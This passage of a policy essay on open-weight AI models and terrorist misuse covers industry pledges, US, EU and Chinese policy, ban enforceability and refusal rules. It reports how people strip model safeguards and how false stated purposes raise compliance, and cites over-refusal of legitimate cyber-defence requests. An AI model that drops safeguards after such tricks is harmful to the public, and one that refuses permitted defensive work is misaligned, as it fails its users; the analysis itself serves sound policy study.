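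The signatories include nearly every kind of company in the supply chain. Chip makers (NVIDIA, AMD and Intel), developers (Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI) and repositories (Hugging Face and GitHub) signed, as did inference providers such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, cloud companies, security firms, application makers and the investors behind many of them. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI did not sign either, which is unsurprising for a letter about American leadership, but they publish some of the strongest open models.

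The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", in particular that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose banning open weights, as well as "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or push innovation abroad. They want the government to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools and to expand access to computing. They also oppose sweeping limits on distillation, but accept legal action against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

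The letter does not mention terrorism. The closest it comes is a line favouring protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard, though reasonable for most technologies, would justify very little against terrorist use of open-weight models at present, because the known cases involve hosted chatbots. Özcan and colleagues take the opposite view, that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake when nobody can recall a published model. The disagreement is about which error is easier to repair. Lawmakers can at least repeal a bad restriction, at some cost to the companies it held back.

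Three days after the letter, NVIDIA and 36 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members build and share open cybersecurity tools. By August 4 it had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Hugging Face, IBM and CrowdStrike. Google, OpenAI and Meta, which signed the letter, do not appear on NVIDIA's list of partners, and neither does Anthropic.

The alliance concedes somewhat more than the letter does. NVIDIA's statement acknowledges that people can weaken a model's safeguards or use it for cyberattacks, but adds that closed systems face such risks too. It opposes "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems and proposes strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation. Rapid remediation suits ordinary software better than published weights, since malicious users can keep the old copy. The statement does not specify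 who would write or enforce the rules against misuse.

One of the alliance's projects could be useful beyond cybersecurity. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* (2026) describes a draft scheme, which the Linux Foundation released for comment in August, for collecting confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses. Its operators would inform the people affected, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish advice. A scheme like this could help inference providers, because a suspected terrorist whose account is closed by one provider can open another with a competitor. However, the draft covers security incidents involving AI agents, and a suspicious customer may not count as one.

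Observers saw self-interest in these efforts. Willison read the letter as an attempt to head off a US ban or limits on open weights, and found that worry understandable after the suspension of Claude Fable 5. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told SecureWorld that many new security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. Neither motive discredits the alliance's tools, because defenders can inspect the tools for themselves.

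The two efforts show that companies along the whole chain can organise within days. But the companies organised to keep something they all wanted. Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to turn away a customer, delete a model or delay a release, and a coalition against terrorist use would have to ask for all three.

### A pledge to refuse something

An earlier agreement did call for refusals. In April 2024 ten companies adopted the Safety by Design commitments against child sexual abuse material. The child-protection group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human had prepared the commitments. The ten companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Some sell closed models, some publish weights, and Civitai runs a repository mainly for models that generate images.

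The commitments cover a model's whole life cycle. Companies promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, evaluate models for child safety before release, and remove from their platforms any models built to produce such material. Developers and hosts that signed had different responsibilities under the same agreement, much as Partnership on AI's map would suggest.

Agreement was easier on child sexual abuse material than it would be on terrorism. The material is illegal almost everywhere, and hardly anyone has a lawful reason to generate it, so a company that blocks it loses few, if any, legitimate customers. The companies also already had tools to detect it. Partnership on AI describes how developers can compare training images with databases of known abuse material and report matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. It also recommends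 separating pictures of children from adult sexual content so that a model doesn't learn to combine them. There is no comparable database for advice to terrorists, because the same advice, such as how to cross a trench on a motorcycle, can help either a fighter or a stunt rider.

There is little evidence on whether the signatories have complied. They agreed to publish progress updates, and Thorn has issued reports on some of the smaller companies, including Civitai, based largely on what those companies told it. Such reports can establish that a company has introduced a filter or a rule, but they are poor evidence of how many abusive models remain in circulation, and a company with bad results has little reason to disclose them. Hugging Face, the main repository for text models, was not among the ten original signatories.

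Pressure from payment companies may have changed Civitai's policies faster than the pledge did. Civitai tightened its rules on explicit images under that pressure in spring 2025, but still lost its card processor in May. Although the dispute was about sexual content generally, most of it legal, it suggests that a coalition wanting repositories to act should consider the companies that process their payments. The danger is that a risk-averse payment company will demand the removal of far more than the coalition intended.

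For terrorism, the closest equivalent would be a narrow promise, such as refusing to host a model whose uploader advertises it for attack planning. Companies could probably agree to that, but it would miss nearly every stripped model, because uploaders seldom advertise them for that purpose and most of their users aren't planning attacks.

### Whether terrorism and AI safety specialists work apart

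Any such agreement needs people who understand both terrorism and language models. Hadley thinks there are too few, and says the most consequential gap in the field is the disconnect between AI safety researchers and the practitioners who deal with terrorism, fraud and child abuse. Hadley also argues that philanthropic funding for AI safety comes mainly from a few funders who worry about catastrophic and existential risks, while harms that are already happening get less attention. Tech Against Terrorism paid for its own benchmark.

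Hadley runs an organisation that would benefit if the money moved, but others have made a similar complaint. According to Breaking Defense, the leading AI companies hired many specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but did comparatively little about guns and ordinary explosives, with which terrorists kill thousands of people a year. The article gives a hypothetical example of militants who capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, and use AI to translate the manual into Bambara. An expert on pathogens would probably not think of testing for that. The article recommends that the companies also hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons. It gives no figures for their existing staff, and OpenAI evidently employs somebody to look for dangerous users, since it made 200 referrals to the police in a quarter.

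The pilot benchmark offers firmer evidence. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations. Hadley infers that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. They may have known too little about terrorism to expect the others. But advice on avoiding surveillance also helps journalists and dissidents, so a developer who knew exactly what terrorists wanted might still decide to answer. Hiring experts would fix the lack of knowledge, but would only clarify the trade-off between hindering terrorists and helping other users.

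AI organisations and counter-terrorism experts do meet. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI brought together UN officials, AI developers and counter-terrorism experts in New York to discuss radicalisation and unconventional weapons, according to its *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026). The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded and which became independent in 2019, had already held events on emerging technologies with the UN's counter-terrorism directorate in 2023, according to GIFCT (2023). In *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*, Verman and Karlen (2026) describe a survey of national security practitioners that their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, ran with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They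 call the survey the first of its kind, which suggests that this sort of collaboration is recent.

Joint research is better evidence of collaboration than meetings, which are easy to arrange. Stephen Casper, whose work on the technical problems of open weights appears earlier, and Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, co-wrote, with others, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove false. This is the kind of collaboration Hadley wants, but the paper covers cyber, biological and chemical terrorism rather than the bombs and raids for which Juelich's interviewees used chatbots. Hadley's complaint about priorities is therefore stronger than the complaint that people work separately.

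Hadley is also too harsh in saying that AI safety researchers have largely ignored how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. The article's own footnotes cite several technical papers on removing refusals and on the weakness of the defences. Hadley's criticism of developers is stronger. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to remove its own model's safeguards. OpenAI had come close to this in 2025, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity and published the results, but it did not do the same for terrorism as a separate subject.

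Experts disagree, so more contact would not give companies a single view to follow. Hadley's article is partly a reply to the sceptical case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026). A company that hired from both sides would get conflicting advice about how much to spend and which requests to block.

Hadley proposes a network that would give specialists on particular harms the training and tools to evaluate models. They would work to common standards and publish their findings. The network would cost far less than most of what the AI industry does. The harder part is that developers would have to let outsiders see their failures, and the specialists would have to decide how much they could publish without giving terrorists a list of the models most likely to help them.

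## Governments, and what happens when some actors stay out

A government can order a repository to delete a model, or fine a developer that skipped its tests, without waiting for companies to make pledges. But its power is weak beyond its borders, which a model's files can cross in minutes. By December 2026 the United States, the European Union and China each had a policy on open models, but none had banned open weights or required developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate subject.

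### The United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The developer of such a model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be used to require a licence to publish models.

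The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. Officials made that distinction later, in the framework they wrote to carry out the order. The White House has not published the framework, but people briefed on it in August described it to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

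Reports differ on which open models the exclusion covers. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as an exemption for those made by US companies, while *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes it as also covering Chinese models. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the review to open models. They do not appear to have done so.

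The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. Officials can have a closed model withdrawn if they find a problem after release, as they did with Claude Fable 5, but they can stop an open model only before release. Developers of open models could object that a secret review with no published criteria might become a licensing requirement in practice. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University and wants open models included, also regards the framework as voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten uncooperative companies with export controls.

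Even if the review included open models, it would do little to prevent bombings, because the order's test measures cyber capabilities. A model could give excellent advice on explosives and still fall outside the review.

Parts of the administration have been much less friendly to open models from China. The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July revived efforts to ban them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Lawfare listed two of the options reportedly under discussion. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would make it harder for the company to buy American goods but would not remove existing copies of its model. The other was an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would directly affect repositories and inference providers. Just Security added several more, including a national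 emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models, a ban on using them in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies.

MacCarthy describes the proposed restrictions as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, which is a commercial grievance. If the US government later asked Chinese developers to help keep models from terrorists, the developers might reasonably suspect it of pursuing the same grievance.

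### The European Union

According to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), most legal frameworks do not yet treat open-weight models differently from closed ones, but the EU's AI Act is a notable exception. The Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation ready for regulators and from supplying it to businesses that build on the model. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

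The exemption covers only developers who publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Llama may not qualify, because Meta's licence restricts some uses.

The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who follow it must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model. The code has no separate category for the guns and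 ordinary explosives that terrorists mostly use.

A threshold based on computing also misses the models that are easiest to run in private. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a tenth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The Act also does little about people who remove a model's refusals. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

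Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on how safe a model has proved to be and on the risks of its setting, so a small model that gave dangerous help could face limits that a large harmless one did not. This would suit the problem of terrorism better than limits based on the computing used in training, but regulators would have to run many more tests, whereas they can estimate that computing from a few facts about how the developer trained the model.

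### China

Since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, observers have predicted that Beijing would eventually force Chinese developers to stop releasing their models' weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, found in August that the open releases had continued.

Beijing has strong reasons to allow open-weight models. Chinese laboratories first caught up partly by building on Meta's Llama, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts, and their own open models have since become the standard choice for many users abroad. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper explain in The Wire China (2026) that Chinese policymakers see open models as a way to modernise industry and reduce the effect of American controls on chip exports. Open models may also help China's diplomacy. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that on July 17, the day after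 Kimi K3 launched, President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization would work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. China can offer those regions free models that ministries can run on their own computers.

China's AI rules have mostly concerned what chatbots may produce. Its 2023 measures on generative AI forbid content that promotes terrorism, but they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover a chatbot that Moonshot runs in Beijing more clearly than a model file someone downloads in Nigeria.

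Chinese regulators have also paid some attention to the files. According to Loke and Casper, in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, but did not require it. In another sign of official concern, a leading think tank with government ties tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper argue that the Chinese government has its own reason to go further, because a disaster involving an open model would provoke a backlash in China as well as in the United States.

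### The joint test of Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 was a chance to see how quickly governments could test a foreign model together. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released their results on July 23, four days before the weights came out.

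*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

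In the second test, models attacked a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, the most capable American models reached step 28.5, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

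Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leading models in these results, but it could still attack a small, poorly defended company without human help once it had a way into the network. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it was easier than most real networks. The institutes called the work preliminary and could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

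The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to see the models' full capability. They didn't need to do this with Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. An attacker interested in hacking would therefore have gained little by removing its safeguards.

The assessment does not cover explosives, biology or attack planning. The two institutes also had no power to stop the release of the weights. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned defenders and appealed to Moonshot in the four days before the release. They had those four days only because Moonshot launched its service before publishing the weights. A developer that publishes the weights on the first day leaves outsiders no time to test the model first.

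Even so, the joint test was much faster than what came before. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat for months while Commerce Department leaders failed to decide what to do with them. The article notes that ten governments, including those of the United States and Britain, already share methods for evaluating models. China could in principle test the same files the same way. Loke and Casper point out that published weights let researchers in either country check the other's findings without trusting anyone, which is rarely possible with closed models or with weapons.

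### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Before their first summit, in Beijing in May, American media reported that the agenda included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, a category that includes terrorists. Loke and Casper note that neither government confirmed this. After the summit, both sides expressed interest in "guardrails" for AI and agreed to hold further talks.

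Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. China and the United States announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matched the White House account, except that the American version called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

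The key sentences from both governments, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention terrorists, non-state actors or open weights. The incident channel might still be useful if, for example, one government learned that a group was running a Chinese model with its safeguards removed on rented computers. But neither government has publicly defined an incident, and sharing news through the channel does not oblige anyone to act on it.

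The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to set "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only concrete example in an interview the next day, saying both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

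That understanding concerns the two countries' own armed forces. Nothing made public from either summit commits them to keep models away from terrorists, and the talks have produced no rule for publishing weights. They have agreed to continue the talks, where they could raise the subject.

Terrorism might be one of the easier subjects to raise, because neither government gains from it. Both voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. MacCarthy adds that they already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and argues that narrow, technical cooperation can continue despite trade disputes. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a working group of technical experts that could later draft shared standards for high-risk open models. But their proposal depends on neither government using safety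 standards to hurt the other's companies.

### Why one holdout can be enough

A holdout is an actor that stays out of a coalition and keeps supplying what the coalition's members restrict. It might be a foreign developer, a repository whose operators object to moderation, or a hosting company that needs the money. A simple calculation shows how much difference one holdout can make.

Suppose that hosts controlling 95% of the supply of a dangerous model refuse to provide it. Someone who tries one source at random succeeds 5% of the time. If each try is independent, the chance that n tries all fail is 0.95^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^n. That chance is about 23% after five tries, and it passes 50% on the 14th try and 90% on the 45th.

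If the coalition grows to cover 99% of supply, a searcher who tries five times has only about a 5% chance of success, and needs 69 tries for a 50% chance. So each extra member helps against people who give up quickly.

Real searchers do better than this because they don't choose at random. If there are 20 hosts of equal size and one holds out, a person who never tries the same host twice has a 25% chance of finding it within five tries and is certain to find it within 20. A person who has read the holdout's name on a forum succeeds the first time. The coalition's share of supply determines how many casual users it turns away, but has very little effect on a determined searcher. A coalition can stop that person only by making every copy inaccessible, including those on private hard drives.

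Model weights are harder to restrict than most physical goods because a single repository outside the agreement can send the same file to everyone who asks, whereas a chemical seller can run out of stock. Each time a host joins the coalition, more users go to the holdouts, which makes holding out more profitable.

A terrorist who needs a service instead of a file faces different odds. An inference provider that stays out of the coalition needs enough machines to serve its customers. Providers that refuse a request may notice who made it, whereas a repository that has deleted a file learns almost nothing about the people who look for it. Suppose that each refusal carries a 10% chance of a report to the police, and that the person keeps trying until a provider either agrees or reports them. Each try has a 5% chance of success and a 9.5% chance of a report, so the report comes first about 66%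 of the time. The 10% is invented and probably too high, since a provider would have to recognise the request as dangerous, but the example shows why members that share warnings can help stop a person who is looking for a provider.

### Who supplies the models

The calculation treated every source as equally important, but one platform dominates. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues report in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Hugging Face has been the main place to share open-weight models since 2019. They analysed the platform's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face.

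They found that the supply of models on the platform had become less concentrated. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. In the year to August 2025, an account called lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of new models, at 16.4%. It repackages other developers' models to run easily on personal computers. DeepSeek had 9.6%, and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 4.6%. The ten largest accounts together had 53%.

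Suppliers in China accounted for 17.1% of those downloads and suppliers in the United States for 15.8%. People with no known affiliation accounted for 33.8%, and international or online groups for another 23.8%. More than half therefore came from suppliers that no single government clearly controls. If DeepSeek took down its own page for a model, dozens of repackaged copies could remain on Hugging Face, which could remove them all.

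China's share has probably grown since. Loke and Casper put it at 41% of Hugging Face downloads in 2026, although China blocks the site. The two figures may not be comparable, because a repackaged DeepSeek model can count towards either DeepSeek or the repackager. But the direction fits other evidence. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reported that most capable open-weight models were Chinese by September, and named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, which come from four different companies.

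Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that Chinese models handled 45–46% of the text that businesses sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. This figure measures use rather than downloads, but Longpre and colleagues had rejected OpenRouter as a source of data because its users and selection of models are not typical.

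If a coalition could recruit only a few members, Hugging Face would come first, followed by the four Chinese developers, the largest repackagers and the cloud companies with enough machines to run the biggest models. American law applies to Hugging Face and the American cloud companies, and Chinese law applies to the developers. Together the two governments could cover most of the supply, but neither could alone. Europe could add pressure through its large market.

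However, a model's popularity is a poor guide to its danger. Longpre and colleagues left out every Hugging Face model with fewer than 200 downloads, which excluded more than half of the models on the platform but only 2.4% of the downloads. A model stripped of its safeguards that suited a terrorist could easily be among those they left out. If Hugging Face began deleting models on a large scale, uploaders could move to existing repositories such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which Chinese users rely on because they cannot reach Hugging Face.

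### Whether a ban could work

MacCarthy has made the clearest case for banning some open models, but calls banning all of them a terrible idea. MacCarthy argues that the government should review both open and closed models before release, because they pose many of the same risks. It should also ban any model that fails, because a review achieves little if the developer can ignore the result.

The usual objection is that nobody could enforce such a ban. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes. An American ban would therefore stop law-abiding American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad could still download the model. According to Open Source For You, US officials have acknowledged that they could not realistically remove models people had already downloaded.

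MacCarthy replies that a ban can work by making models harder to get. Most people get a model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of these companies. Outlawed models would still exist, but people would have to look for them where stolen credit cards and illegal drugs are sold. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws.

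Of the three comparisons, guns are the least similar to model files, since somebody has to make and smuggle them, while a file can be copied for free. Copyright infringement is closer, but it remains common despite being illegal, which supports Peng's argument. The comparison with child sexual abuse material helps MacCarthy most, since that material is also digital and the law has largely kept it off mainstream sites. Unlike that material, though, a capable model has thousands of lawful users even if it fails a safety review.

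Peng and MacCarthy are partly describing different people. A ban would probably deter someone who has a passing interest in violence and would give up after one failed search. Many of the known plotters used ChatGPT, presumably because it was the easiest tool to find, so convenience seems to matter to them. A ban would be less likely to stop Boko Haram's units, because one of their foreign trainers could bring a banned model on a memory stick.

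How much a ban would hurt lawful users depends on what it covers. If one model failed a review and a similar one passed, most users could switch within days. A ban on all Chinese open models would affect the many American companies that use them because they are cheap. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls such a blanket ban "imprudent and short-sighted", but accepts that people can reasonably question the security of particular models. Peng's objection is much stronger against the blanket ban than against MacCarthy's narrower one.

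MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. One objection to reviewing open models is that users can strip the safeguards after a model passes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards by distilling or fine-tuning it. They can, but the developer of a closed model can respond when that happens. Some users will run an open model without its safeguards, so a review would have to test it that way, and perhaps few capable models would pass.

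A ban is easier to enforce before a model is published, because there are no public copies to track down. American law can stop Meta from publishing a model, but not Moonshot, which is Chinese. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target chokepoints (steps that most users must go through and that someone can control).

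MacCarthy accepts this limit and sees the real enforcement problem as offshore companies and customers that American law cannot easily reach. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China and wants the United States to use access to the American market as leverage. Every model, foreign or domestic, open or closed, would have to meet American safety rules to be sold or used in the United States. The administration has given up this leverage by exempting open models from its own review.

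The leverage is probably real but modest. Moonshot presumably has paying customers in the United States and would not want to lose them. But the Chinese government values open models for reasons unrelated to American sales, and might see the condition as another trade barrier. If China agreed to hold back models that failed a shared test, its regulators could act before the weights were public.

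## Why terrorist use is hard to single out

Even a coalition that included every important repository, provider and government would need a rule for its members to apply. The rule could target the user, by turning away members of terrorist groups. It could target the purpose, by refusing anyone planning an attack. Or it could target the content, by refusing to give anyone instructions for a bomb. Each kind of rule would stop some attackers, but none works well alone.

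### Targeting the user

A rule that restricts certain users needs a way to identify them. Banks check their customers against lists of banned people and groups, and AI companies could do the same, but such lists would probably have missed some attackers known to have used AI. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 was a serving American soldier. Police described the attack as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025.

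Lists work better against organised groups, but members can use accounts in other people's names. Foreign trainers set up accounts for Boko Haram's commanders. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no account to check.

The Breaking Defense article proposes that AI companies work with police and intelligence agencies to find accounts used for illicit activity, even when the conversations break no terms of use. Agencies may know things a company doesn't, such as which email address belongs to a recruiter. But companies would then investigate people whose conversations look innocent, on the basis of an official's claim that they are dangerous. The risk to lawful users depends on which government makes the request.

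Governments do not agree on who is a terrorist. UN members have negotiated over a general convention on terrorism for more than two decades without settling on a definition. They disagree, for example, about whether it should cover armed resistance to foreign occupation. AI companies have not settled the matter either. Heath (2026) reports in *Closing the Gap* that the system cards (safety reports published with models) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention extremism but do not define it.

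Governments can use a loose definition of terrorism or extremism to silence their opponents. In 2021 a Moscow court banned the organisation of Alexei Navalny, then Russia's best-known opposition leader, as extremist. In 2022 another Moscow court found that Meta had engaged in extremist activity and banned Facebook and Instagram. A repository that honoured every government's list would therefore have to exclude Meta, which develops Llama. Heath notes that Russia and Sri Lanka have restricted major platforms over alleged support for extremism or misinformation about terrorist attacks.

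A coalition could limit this danger by using a narrower list, such as the UN Security Council's list of people and groups associated with al-Qaeda and Islamic State. That list includes Boko Haram. Every UN member has to enforce it, and no government can add a domestic critic on its own. But it omits most right-wing extremists and almost everyone who acts alone.

The developer of an open-weight model can't exclude anyone after release, but it can decide beforehand which attackers to test for. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often don't describe these attackers, or describe them inconsistently. Zhang proposes specifying an attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and available time. The Finnish teenager and a Boko Haram unit would differ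 on nearly all of these, so a test designed around one would reveal little about the other. Zhang devised these profiles for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but they would also suit bombings. They make test results easier to interpret, but they can't identify one attacker among a million people who download a model.

### Targeting the purpose

A chemistry teacher and a terrorist may ask a model the same question but plan to use the answer differently. The model cannot observe their plans, so its safeguards often depend on what the user says. In its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism varied the stated reason for requests while keeping the technical content the same. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research, so lying about the purpose made compliance about two and a half times as likely.

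The 17% average may include the two stripped models in the sample, which complied with nearly every request. If so, they account for about seven of the 17 points, and the other 25 models helped a self-declared attacker about 11% of the time.

Developers could train models to ignore a user's stated purpose, but they would then have to choose one standard for everyone. Honest researchers would lose more than half of the help they get now if models treated every user like a self-declared attacker, while treating every user like a researcher would let attackers get the same help as researchers without lying about their purpose.

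Stating a purpose can also make a model more likely to refuse an honest user. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest.

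Students may have mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of this difference. But when the researchers removed the statement of permission and reran the same tasks, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so most of the difference seems to come from the statement itself. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat claims of authority as a jailbreaking trick, since attackers make them too.

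The two studies used different models and subjects, so they do not contradict each other. In both, the model could not check what the user typed.

A user's earlier questions sometimes reveal the purpose of a request. Gizmodo reported on a test in which researchers asked Claude for the best places in Dublin to buy fixed-blade knives. A camper could ask the same question, but this user had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school, and Claude refused because of the pattern. Claude did best in the test, but it refused to give practical help in only 49 of 72 cases.

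This method does not rely on the user being honest, but it does require the whole conversation. Someone who starts a new chat for each question, or spreads the questions over several services, reveals very little in each conversation. An open-weight model running on a private computer can detect the same pattern, but it cannot alert anyone, and the user can remove its safeguards.

### Targeting the content

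A rule about content avoids arguments over who counts as a terrorist, because bomb instructions are dangerous whatever the motive. It works best on material that few people need for lawful reasons. In the pilot, models refused most requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. They helped with most requests about planning and avoiding detection.

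Developers could close some of these gaps with little effect on lawful users. Hardly anyone has a lawful need for instructions to make an improvised chemical weapon, so models could refuse those as reliably as they refuse instructions for explosives. Requests for help with planning or secrecy are much harder to restrict because they look like ordinary ones. Someone who asks how to move ten people across a city on a schedule is probably organising an event, and someone who wants to avoid surveillance may be hiding from a violent former partner.

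Attackers may need this ordinary help most. Breaking Defense lists poor logistics and technical incompetence among the main reasons terrorist attacks fail. A model that refused every question about explosives could still help a competent bomb-maker plan the journey to the target.

The same article recommends stronger safeguards around translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. That would burden museums, bomb-disposal charities and soldiers with captured equipment, who may all need the same translations. A company could make exceptions for these groups because they are few and easy to identify, but not for everyone who asks for help with a schedule.

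In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) offer a more careful content rule. They argue that banning whole topics blocks legitimate defenders, gives inconsistent results, and fails when an attacker disguises a request or splits it into harmless-looking pieces. They would have a model weigh how much an answer could help an attack against how much it could help a defence. Most of them work at the AI security company Irregular, whose *Same Request, Different Outcome* adds that others could audit decisions made this way.

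The same approach could help with terrorism, because advice on recognising a bomb is useful to the public, while advice on making one deadlier is useful to almost nobody except terrorists. It would not settle cases where the same answer helps terrorists and other users equally, such as advice on avoiding surveillance.

### Why even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people

A company could combine all three kinds of evidence in one test and still flag far more innocent people than attackers, because attackers are rare. The following example uses invented numbers.

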